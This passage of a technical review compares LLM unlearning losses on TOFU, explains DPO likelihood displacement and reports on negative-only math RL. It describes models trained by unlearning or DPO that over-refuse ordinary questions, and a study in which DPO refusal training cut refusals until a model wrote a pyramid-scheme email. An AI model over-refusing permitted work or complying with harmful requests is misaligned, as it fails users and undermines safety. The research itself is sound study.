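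Zhang, Lin and colleagues also ran a simulation that included DPO. They trained a small classifier on artificial data, then made it forget 200 examples while trying to preserve its behaviour on 1,000 others. Under gradient ascent, predictions on the retained examples kept moving away from those of a classifier that had never seen the forget set, even with a retain loss and a step size one tenth of NPO's. With a retain loss added to either NPO or DPO, the gap grew slowly and then levelled off. NPO was stable without any good answers, so the stability more likely comes from the fading weight it shares with DPO than from training on good answers.

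### Forgetting invented authors

The main test in 2024 was TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. It contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from TOFU. Zhang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). For comparison, they trained another copy only on the authors to be kept. This retrained model shows how a model behaves when it has never learned about the others.

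Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. For each question, the metric divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a correct paraphrase, after adjusting for length. A statistical test compares the distribution of these ratios in the two models. Its p-value is the forget quality, and a value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting because the test finds no significant difference between the models. A model can fail by forgetting too little or by making the right answer less likely than a model that never saw the data would. The test is stricter on larger tasks, since the 1% task has only 40 questions and the 10% task has hundreds.

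Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores. They cover the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world, with three measures for each: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a version of the ratio above. A harmonic mean is zero if any one score is zero, so a model can have zero utility without having lost all its abilities.

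At 1%, several methods achieved meaningful forgetting, and the NPO versions came close to a perfect score. Gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5%, only NPO and its variants had a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss exceeded that threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. These results somewhat overstate how well every method forgets, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues plotted each one at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. With more weight on the retain loss, NPO also exceeded the threshold when forgetting 50% or 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55.

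Models trained with gradient ascent tended to produce repeated words or gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used "I don't know" and similar sentences as the good answers for DPO, and the DPO models also gave these replies to commonsense questions. So did models trained only on those replies. Models trained using NPO with a retain loss gave fluent but false answers about the authors they were trained to forget, and answered other questions correctly.

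DPO's forget quality is low partly because its target answer is "I don't know", while the retrained model makes up plausible details about the missing authors. Answering "I don't know" to a commonsense question is a fault regardless of the target.

Adding a retain loss to NPO improved forgetting as well as utility, which surprised Zhang, Lin and colleagues. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as they increased the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, then fell as they increased it to 5, while utility rose throughout. They suggest that the retained examples preserve the usual form of an answer, so that NPO mainly removes the facts. The model would then write well-formed sentences with the wrong details, much like the retrained model's guesses. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the sample answers. The later fall is easier to explain, because a very heavy retain loss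 leaves NPO with little influence on the update.

### Newer losses and a closer look at the gradients

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, examined when the damage arises during training. Like endpoint probing, their method takes the inner product of two gradients, here to estimate how much a step on an unlearning loss changes performance on the forget set or on everything else. When they trained Llama-2-7B on the 5% TOFU task with gradient ascent, the harm to the forget set and the harm to other material followed the same course and reached a similar size, mostly between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. NPO had much smaller effects on both, and with beta at 1 or 2 it harmed the forget set more than the rest.

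They trace the excess to the gradient of log p, where p is the model's current probability for a token. This gradient equals the gradient of p divided by p, so tokens whose probability is already low get extra weight. Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term by p^α. With α at 5, the value they used for the 1% and 5% tasks, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of only 0.03, so training concentrates on tokens the model predicts with confidence. They also applied NPO's weight to each token separately instead of to the whole answer.

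The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, with a KL penalty on retained data added to every loss. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. It should stay high for retained authors and fall for forgotten ones.

| Loss on the forget set | Utility, 1% task | Utility, 5% task | Utility, 10% task | Extraction, retained authors (5%) | Extraction, forgotten authors (5%) |
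|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Positive-only training on replacement answers | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

On the 5% task, NPO removed most of the model's ability to reproduce answers about authors it was supposed to remember, although its utility score of 0.53 looks tolerable. Weighted gradient ascent kept far more of that ability and forgot more thoroughly, and its forgetting term used neither a good answer nor a reference model. Positive-only training preserved utility but left the old answers at least as easy to extract as before. No method reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 5% or 10% task with this model, although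 NPO with a retain loss had done so in the 2024 experiments. The two studies used different training lengths and retain terms, so NPO's earlier success may depend on such choices.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to NPO's reference model. Because of it, NPO's weight starts at 1 both for an answer the model knew by heart and for one it barely knew. Fan and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on the easy examples and can push them too far. Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and uses the average probability per token:

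L = (2/β) log(1 + e^γ × P^β)

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the bad answer, and γ is an adjustable margin. With γ at 0 and beta at 4.5, SimNPO gives an answer with a P of 0.9 a weight of about 0.77, and an equally long answer with a P of 0.3 a weight of about 0.009, before dividing each weight by the answer's length. Suppressing an answer that is already unlikely also strengthens the squeezing effect, which is another reason to give it little weight. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, SimNPO resembled the retrained model more closely than NPO did, especially on answers the original model had memorised well.

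### The same task for all three objectives

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of gradient ascent, NPO and DPO. It tests each method on the 10% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-1B, using a retain loss and 27 tuning trials per method. Its utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers to questions about the forgotten authors, scaled so that the original model scores 1. The forgetting score rises as less of the targeted knowledge remains. The privacy score measures how closely the model matches a retrained one when an attacker tries to work out which examples were in its training data.

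| Loss on the forget set | Utility | Forgetting | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (retrained model) | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DPO, with "I don't know" as the good answer | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| DPO, with a plausible invented answer | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
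| Positive-only training on "I don't know" | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

NPO and DPO perform nearly equally. NPO keeps slightly more utility and DPO forgets slightly more, but different tuning could easily reverse this. Gradient ascent, by contrast, removes almost all trace of the authors and loses about a fifth of the utility. That loss is far from a collapse, so a retain loss and careful tuning can keep even gradient ascent usable on this task.

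The ranking depends on what the developer wants. SimNPO comes first overall because it forgets about as much as the retrained model. When Dorna and colleagues left out the privacy score, gradient ascent rose from last to first with 0.87, ahead of DPO at 0.71, NPO at 0.69 and SimNPO at 0.49. A developer removing personal data has reason to want the result to resemble a retrained model, whereas a developer removing instructions for a weapon may be happy for the model to forget more.

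### Lost knowledge, lost fluency and excessive refusal

A single utility score may not show what has gone wrong. A model that has lost knowledge writes normally but gets facts wrong. One that has lost fluency produces repetitive or meaningless text. A model that refuses too much may still have knowledge and fluency, but it has learned to give the same unhelpful reply to too many prompts.

Gradient ascent is the objective most likely to destroy fluency, since it keeps lowering the answer's probability after the model has stopped giving it. Training toward a good answer at the same time doesn't remove the danger unless the negative part of the loss has a weight that fades, as happened with the model that repeated "when". NPO usually keeps the text readable, but used alone it can cause a serious loss of knowledge. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan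 and Cohan, 2026) used NPO to make OLMo-3-7B forget claims from computer science papers. In two runs with different questions, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 58.8 to 39.4 and 27.7, where random guessing would give about 25. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it still scored about 70, compared with 76 before. Some of the MMLU loss may come from the format, since the forget set included multiple-choice questions and training made their correct letters less likely.

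Excessive refusal comes mainly from objectives that use a refusal as the good answer, including DPO and positive-only training. These objectives reward "I don't know" on the forget set, and the model may learn that reply most easily by giving it more often on all questions. NPO doesn't reward any particular reply, so it doesn't directly teach refusal. A developer using DPO can also choose a different good answer. One version uses plausible inventions, but the model then learns to state falsehoods.

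### How far the safeguards work

Paul and colleagues tested the retain loss on models from 2024 and 2025. They also compared training all the weights to using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B. Lower accuracy on the targeted questions means more forgetting. Each run targeted a different set of questions about the same claims.

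| Training | Targeted questions, run 1 | MMLU, run 1 | Targeted questions, run 2 | MMLU, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.2 | 58.8 | 89.2 | 58.8 |
| NPO, LoRA | 73.5 | 39.4 | 54.5 | 27.7 |
| NPO with retain loss, LoRA | 81.5 | 58.3 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
| SimNPO, LoRA | 75.4 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 37.9 |
| SimNPO with retain loss, LoRA | 70.0 | 58.3 | 86.8 | 58.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss, LoRA | 58.2 | 56.4 | 83.6 | 57.5 |
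| NPO, all weights | 89.6 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 57.5 |

The first run with SimNPO is good evidence that a retain loss protects general ability. Adding it raised MMLU from 43.7 to 58.3 even though the model also forgot more of the targeted material. In most of the other pairs, the version with a retain loss forgot less, which would have reduced the damage anyway. Gradient ascent with a retain loss also did well. In the first run, it forgot far more than NPO with a retain loss and scored only two points lower on MMLU.

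A retain loss protects the material it covers but may protect little beyond it. When Paul and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B to forget medical claims, using NPO with a retain loss, accuracy on retained claims from related papers rose from 63% to 70% in one run and 79% in the other. But MMLU fell from 64.8 to 47.3 and 43.2, damage that a check of the retain set alone would have missed. The models also forgot a great deal, with accuracy on the targeted questions falling from 72% to 27% and from 56% to 7%. Gradient ascent with a retain loss kept MMLU above 63 on the same task, but the model forgot much less.

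Training fewer weights didn't prevent damage in these experiments. NPO without a retain loss badly harmed OLMo under LoRA but barely affected it when all the weights were trained. Training a small set of added weights is therefore enough to ruin a model's score on a broad test. The LoRA models also forgot much more, so these results don't show that LoRA is worse at a given level of forgetting.

Gradient ascent can work if the developer stops it at the right moment. In the TOFU runs of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, that moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern, and on the smallest task it came after six steps. Outside a benchmark, the developer also can't use forget quality to decide when to stop, because measuring it requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. The developer can still track general ability and the remaining knowledge of the forget set,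 as Dorna and colleagues did when choosing their settings. A fading weight works like early stopping applied to each example or token separately, which is how Wang, Zhou and colleagues explain why weighted gradient ascent succeeds.

The choice of examples to suppress also affects the damage. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found that general ability suffers more when the model's internal representations of the forget set are widely spread out. They removed the 10% of examples furthest from the rest, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the remainder. This improved the balance between forgetting and general ability for gradient ascent, NPO and positive-only refusal training, all combined with a retain set. The model also largely forgot the removed examples, because suppression spread to them from the similar examples that remained.

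## Why can training on pairs make the good answer less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the good answer has risen relative to that of the bad one, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.40, gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.20, and writes something else the rest of the time. The table compares two possible results of training on that refusal and that harmful answer, with beta set to 1.

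| | Refusal | Listed harmful answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Refusal rises | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Refusal falls | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

In both results, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's grows tenfold, so the loss is the same. But in the result where the refusal becomes less likely, the total probability of answers outside the training pair nearly doubles. Some of these answers may be other refusals, and some may be harmful.

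*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this property likelihood underdetermination, because the loss alone doesn't determine where either probability ends up. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the good answers' average log-probability over a training run that lowers the loss. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

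Displacement is common in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how the probabilities of both answers tend to approach zero. *ACPO* (2026) found that, in a model that reads both images and text, DPO made the good answers more likely at first and then steadily less likely.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers and interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur without any of these by training models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They fine-tuned each model briefly on the desired words, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with beta at 0.1. They did this with ten different prompts for each pair of words.

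When the two words were opposites, such as "Yes" preferred to "No", the lost probability mostly went to variants such as "yes", which is a separate token. The results were worse when the words had similar meanings. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, and it was among the three biggest gainers in all eight runs in which the loss fell steadily.

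But the reversal was brief. By step 25, "no" and "No" with a space in front had taken almost all the probability. In Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, each word of opposite meaning was among those that gained the most probability in only one or two runs, and by step 100 the good word had gained probability overall. A developer who stops early could still get a model that gives the opposite of the desired answer.

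### Why similar answers are risky

Ren's account of the squeezing effect doesn't predict that "Yes" would rise, because DPO directly pushes only two logits when both answers are single tokens. But a model can't adjust its logits independently. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has a list of its own, the unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists: multiply the matching numbers and add the results. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction

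unembedding of the good token − unembedding of the bad token

and this movement also changes the logits of other tokens.

Suppose each token's unembedding has two numbers, the first for negative meaning and the second for emphasis, so that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.5, −1). Moving it by that amount changes the logit of "Never" by −1.75, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The loss falls because "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. Training also changes the unembeddings, which raises the logit of "No" directly, so whether "No" becomes more or less likely depends on which effect is larger.

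In the real models, most of the difference between the two unembeddings was unrelated to the good word. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along the unembedding of "No" had a length of 0.16, and the part at right angles to it had a length of 3.14.

In longer answers the model has a new hidden embedding at every position, and the similarity of these embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues summarise it in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

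CHES = G · B − G · G

Here G is the sum of the good answer's hidden embeddings, B is the same sum for the bad answer, and the dot is an inner product. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the good answer's probability. The derivation treats each hidden embedding as something training can adjust freely, and it sets a group of varying coefficients to one, so the score needed an experimental test.

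To test whether the CHES score predicts displacement, the drop in a good answer's probability, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by that score and ran DPO separately on five groups of 512. Good answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, didn't predict displacement. The CHES score partly reflects length. Nearly all hidden embeddings have positive inner products with one another, so a long bad answer scores higher.

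*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a different condition for when a single DPO step makes an answer more likely. The answer must win its comparisons more often than the current model implies; if it wins less often, it becomes less likely. This could explain why a good answer becomes less likely when the model already overrates it. The analysis can't explain the rise of "Yes", though, because an answer absent from the data receives no update.

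### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more, training them on about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. For each prompt, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above a harmful answer, and when both answers were of the same kind, another model chose the better one. They used only the DPO loss, with beta set to 0.1.

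After one pass through the data, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts the models hadn't trained on.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. For example, one request asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, and Llama's two answers declined in almost the same words. DPO trained the model to prefer one polite refusal to the other, and afterwards the model wrote the email. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs of refusals and on the pairs of harmful answers, and each time refusals dropped as they had with the full dataset. They used the largest learning rate that still lowered the loss, so refusals might have dropped less at a lower rate.

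They then tried three remedies. One added ordinary training on the good answer to the DPO loss. Another used human-labelled pairs, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. That left fewer than 20 pairs, most of which also paired a refusal with a harmful answer. The table shows the average change in the good answers' log-probability.

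| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus ordinary training on the good answer | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, and by more than with the added term |

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again.

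### When displacement is harmless

The filtered models refused more often even though their good answers had become much less likely. A falling log-probability is therefore a warning sign, but a developer also has to sample from the model to see what has replaced those answers. Displacement is harmless if the model gives a different refusal instead, but dangerous if training suppresses refusals in general and the model's main alternative is to comply. The dangerous case is most likely when both answers in a pair are refusals.

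A later safety test had the opposite result from the refusal experiment. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, fine-tuned base models from eight families to follow instructions and then trained them on a safety preference dataset. DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, even though it made the good answers much less likely, at least in the Gemma-2 model whose probabilities they plotted. But DPO also increased over-refusal and lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests. So displacement can occur with too much refusal as well as too little.

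Sometimes a developer should want the good answer to become less likely. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that a pair shows only which of its two answers is better, and both may be worse than what the model already writes. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback dataset, so training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make those answers more likely could lower its quality.

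### Repairing the pairs and the loss

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore let the developer choose the direction in which the good answer moves. Their anchored preference optimization (APO) has two main versions:

APO-zero: L = −σ(β log R(good)) + σ(β log R(bad))

APO-down: L = σ(β log R(good)) − σ(β log R(good) − β log R(bad))

R is again the ratio to the reference model, and σ is the logistic function. APO-zero raises the probability of the good answer and lowers that of the bad one, while APO-down lowers both, the bad one more. In both versions the effect weakens once the probabilities have moved far from the reference.

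They also changed the pairs, using a method they call CLAIR, in which the model writes an answer and GPT-4-turbo improves it with as few changes as possible. The original becomes the bad answer and the revision the good one, so most differences between them affect quality. The table shows how much each combination improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MixEval-Hard, a broad test of difficult questions. The model started at 41.45%. All the datasets used the same 32,000 prompts, and each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints.

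| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Positive-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, ranked by a judge | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a judge | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| CLAIR revisions | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's separate answer preferred to the model's own | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |

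The largest gain, 7.65 points, closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. Picking the best checkpoint inflates these figures, since the average gain over all 18 was 2.93 points. On a later version of the test, the best gain with CLAIR pairs was 5.95 points for APO-zero and 5.05 for DPO, so the size of APO-zero's advantage is uncertain. As predicted, APO-down did best when the preferred answers came mostly from weaker models.

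CLAIR seems to contradict the advice to use clearly different answers, because its revisions share much of their wording with the originals. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since the number of edits doesn't predict the CHES score well. The two studies also had different aims. Pairs for refusal training should contrast refusing with complying, while pairs for improving an explanation should isolate the mistake.

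Pairs that differ in one token cause a further problem for DPO. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 3 + 5 = 8 paired with 3 + 5 = 7. Suppose the reference model gave 8 and 7 the same probability, and training has brought the probability of 8 to 0.8 and that of 7 to 0.05. With beta at 0.1, DPO's weight on the pair has dropped only from 0.50 to 0.43, so DPO keeps training on the pair almost as strongly as at the start.

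Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss sets the push separately for each token, without comparing answers. If p is the token's current probability and q its probability under the reference model, the strength of the push on its logit, before dividing by the answer's length, is

p(1 − q)/q when p is below q

1 − p when p is at or above q

The push has no beta to tune. It is strongest when the token is at its reference probability and weakens as the probability rises or falls from there. For a bad token that starts at 0.5, the push is the same as in unlikelihood training.

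On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BNF gave most of DPO's improvement in chat and reduced accuracy in mathematics much less. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 36.1% to 52.1% with BNF and to 62.2% with DPO. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 77.0% with BNF and to 70.5% with DPO. A DPO variant with an added term for ordinary training on the good answer scored 44.9% on Arena-Hard and 79.2% on mathematics, so the added term preserved accuracy in mathematics but lost much of the improvement in chat. The pattern didn't hold on Mistral-7B, where BNF did better than DPO on Arena-Hard and worse on mathematics.

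Guo and colleagues trace underdetermination to DPO's regulariser, which can be hard to see in the usual formula. They prove that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible answers, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. One raises or lowers each answer's log-probability according to how often people prefer it to other answers. The other, the regulariser, keeps the model near the reference by comparing answers with one another, whether or not anyone has labelled them. In ordinary DPO, the regulariser covers only the labelled pair, so a fall in log-probability that both answers share doesn't change it.

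Their method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), extends the regulariser to all unlabelled answers. It treats them as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled answers. In the opening example, this is the column for all other answers, which went to 0.16 in one case and 0.79 in the other. PRO includes that column in its comparisons, so the two results no longer have to receive the same loss. If the regulariser is strong enough for a best solution to exist, preferred answers gain probability relative to unlabelled ones in that solution.

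Guo and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results over a range of beta values. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, PRO scored 20.2% and DPO 18.4%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, PRO scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2%. DPO did slightly better on ARC, a set of science questions. In a separate experiment with Pythia-6.9B and beta at 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and their win rate fell, while the length and win rate of PRO's answers stayed steady.

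Cherednichenko and Klypa use a simpler restraint in their loss, Suan, which adds β log cosh(½ log R) for each answer to a comparison between the two. This penalty is zero when R is 1 and grows if either answer becomes much more or less likely than it was under the reference model. Suan protected against harmful requests almost as well as DPO, with less over-refusal and better answers. In the main comparison, the researchers tuned Suan but left the other methods at their default settings. However, Suan still had the least over-refusal and the best answers when they varied β for Suan, DPO and a safety-specific variant of DPO.

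### Does the comparison itself help?

BNF and APO-zero can learn from a good and a bad answer without comparing them. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaving out the comparison makes results worse. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss handles each score separately. The study compared four pairwise losses, including DPO, with four pointwise losses, including APO-zero. All eight methods started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same pairs and had their settings tuned in a similar way, so the experiment isolates the form of the loss.

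On Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B models trained with pairwise losses won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons, and those trained with pointwise losses won between 13.5% and 17.3%. The weakest method was ASFT, which in its original form combines ordinary training on the good answer with unlikelihood on the whole bad answer. The margins of error for DPO and APO-zero overlap, but the grouping is unlikely to be chance, because this division gave the largest difference of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on Mistral-7B. Results were mixed on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and nearly all the methods won more than 90% of comparisons on summarising Reddit posts.

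The test doesn't show that a developer needs paired data, because the pointwise methods had pairs too. Mao and colleagues removed one answer at random from every pair and trained with BNF on the rest. The win rate on Arena-Hard was 48.4%, compared with 52.1% using complete pairs and 36.1% before training. Since this also halved the number of answers, the lack of pairing may not explain the small drop. Guo and colleagues found that a version of PRO that uses separate labels for good and bad answers did about as well as their paired version.

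A pairwise loss is unaffected by changes that raise or lower the scores of all a prompt's answers equally. Guo and colleagues consider this a defect, but Gorbatovski and colleagues use it to explain the advantage of pairwise losses. Some prompts have higher scores than others for all their answers. A pointwise loss uses part of the model's limited capacity to change that shared level, while a pairwise loss leaves that capacity for ordering the answers. On this account, pointwise losses do as well as pairwise ones when the task is easy enough to leave spare capacity, and neither kind has an advantage when the task is too hard. A loss can also combine a comparison with a limit on how far the answers' probabilities move together, as Suan and the paired version of PRO do. The benchmarks behind Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation measure helpfulness and mathematics, where a shared fall in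 probability is often harmless, so they don't establish which form is safer for training refusals.

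## Can a model improve from negative examples alone?

Math problems are a clean way to test negative-only training, because a program can check the final answers and nobody has to write good or bad examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each problem several times and the program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested these two parts of training separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Positive sample reinforcement updates the model only on its right answers, and negative sample reinforcement updates it only on its wrong ones.

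Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The models wrote eight answers to each problem. The negative-only loss lowers each token's probability and stops once it is a fifth below its value when the model wrote the answer. The only other term is a very small bonus for keeping the model's predictions spread out. They used no retain loss and got better results without the usual KL penalty.

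### Accuracy over many attempts

They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@k at large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k, while a model that solves each problem half the time scores 50% at Pass@1 but 99.6% at Pass@8.

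To reduce noise, Zhu and colleagues sampled n answers to each problem and counted the c correct ones. They then calculated the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include a correct one, and averaged it over the problems:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems.

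| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Wrong answers, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone gave nearly all of GRPO's improvement at Pass@1 and lost nothing at Pass@256. Training on correct answers alone raised Pass@1 by 11 points, but the model fell behind its untrained version when given more attempts. This happened within 4 attempts on MATH, 8 on AMC23 and 16 on AIME 2025, the last two being smaller sets of contest problems. The AIME results are noisy because the contest has only 30 problems, and negative-only training led GRPO on it by a single problem at Pass@256.

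Qwen3-4B can answer directly or reason at length first, and Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in the direct mode. After training on wrong answers alone, it scored 94.0% at Pass@1 and 98.0% at Pass@64 on MATH, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. The original model scored 94.5% and 97.8% in its reasoning mode, so training seems to have brought out an ability the model already had. Training on correct answers alone did not, and it lowered the scores on MATH.

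### Why the two halves differ

The difference is puzzling because the two halves have the same goal in theory. Since probabilities add up to one, lowering the total for wrong answers is the same as raising the total for correct ones. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B, each with probability 0.3, and one wrong answer, C, with probability 0.4. If each answer is a single token, a step on one sampled answer changes the logits as shown in the table.

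| Sampled answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| B, correct | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| C, wrong | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

When each row is weighted by how often the model samples that answer, the two positive rows add up to +0.12, +0.12 and −0.24, which is the same as the weighted negative row. But each training step uses only a few samples. If A happens to come up, positive training makes A more likely and B less likely. A then comes up more often, and the model can end up with only one way of solving the problem. A negative step makes both A and B more likely.

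Entropy, which measures this variety, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when one token dominates. In the runs by Zhu and colleagues, entropy dropped quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to its original level under negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. Penalising a wrong token favours the alternatives that the model already rates highly, whereas a bonus for high entropy alone would make implausible tokens more likely and confident, correct ones less likely.

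Sampling also makes penalties less frequent as wrong answers become rarer, which doesn't happen with gradient ascent on a fixed forget set. A wrong token with a probability of 0.005 is pushed down at almost full strength when it appears, but it appears only about once in 200 attempts. Once all eight sampled answers to a problem are correct, none of them is penalised.

The brake doesn't work indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. Their weighted variant, which didn't show this decline, keeps a little of the positive half:

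L = 0.1 × (positive half) + (negative half)

On MATH, it had the best or joint best score for every k up to 64.

### Models that lack the skill

Both of these models were already good at mathematics. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, including SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles their models could hardly solve. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and removed either the correct or the wrong answers from its updates. The table shows accuracy in percent.

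| Model and test | Before training | Both halves | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
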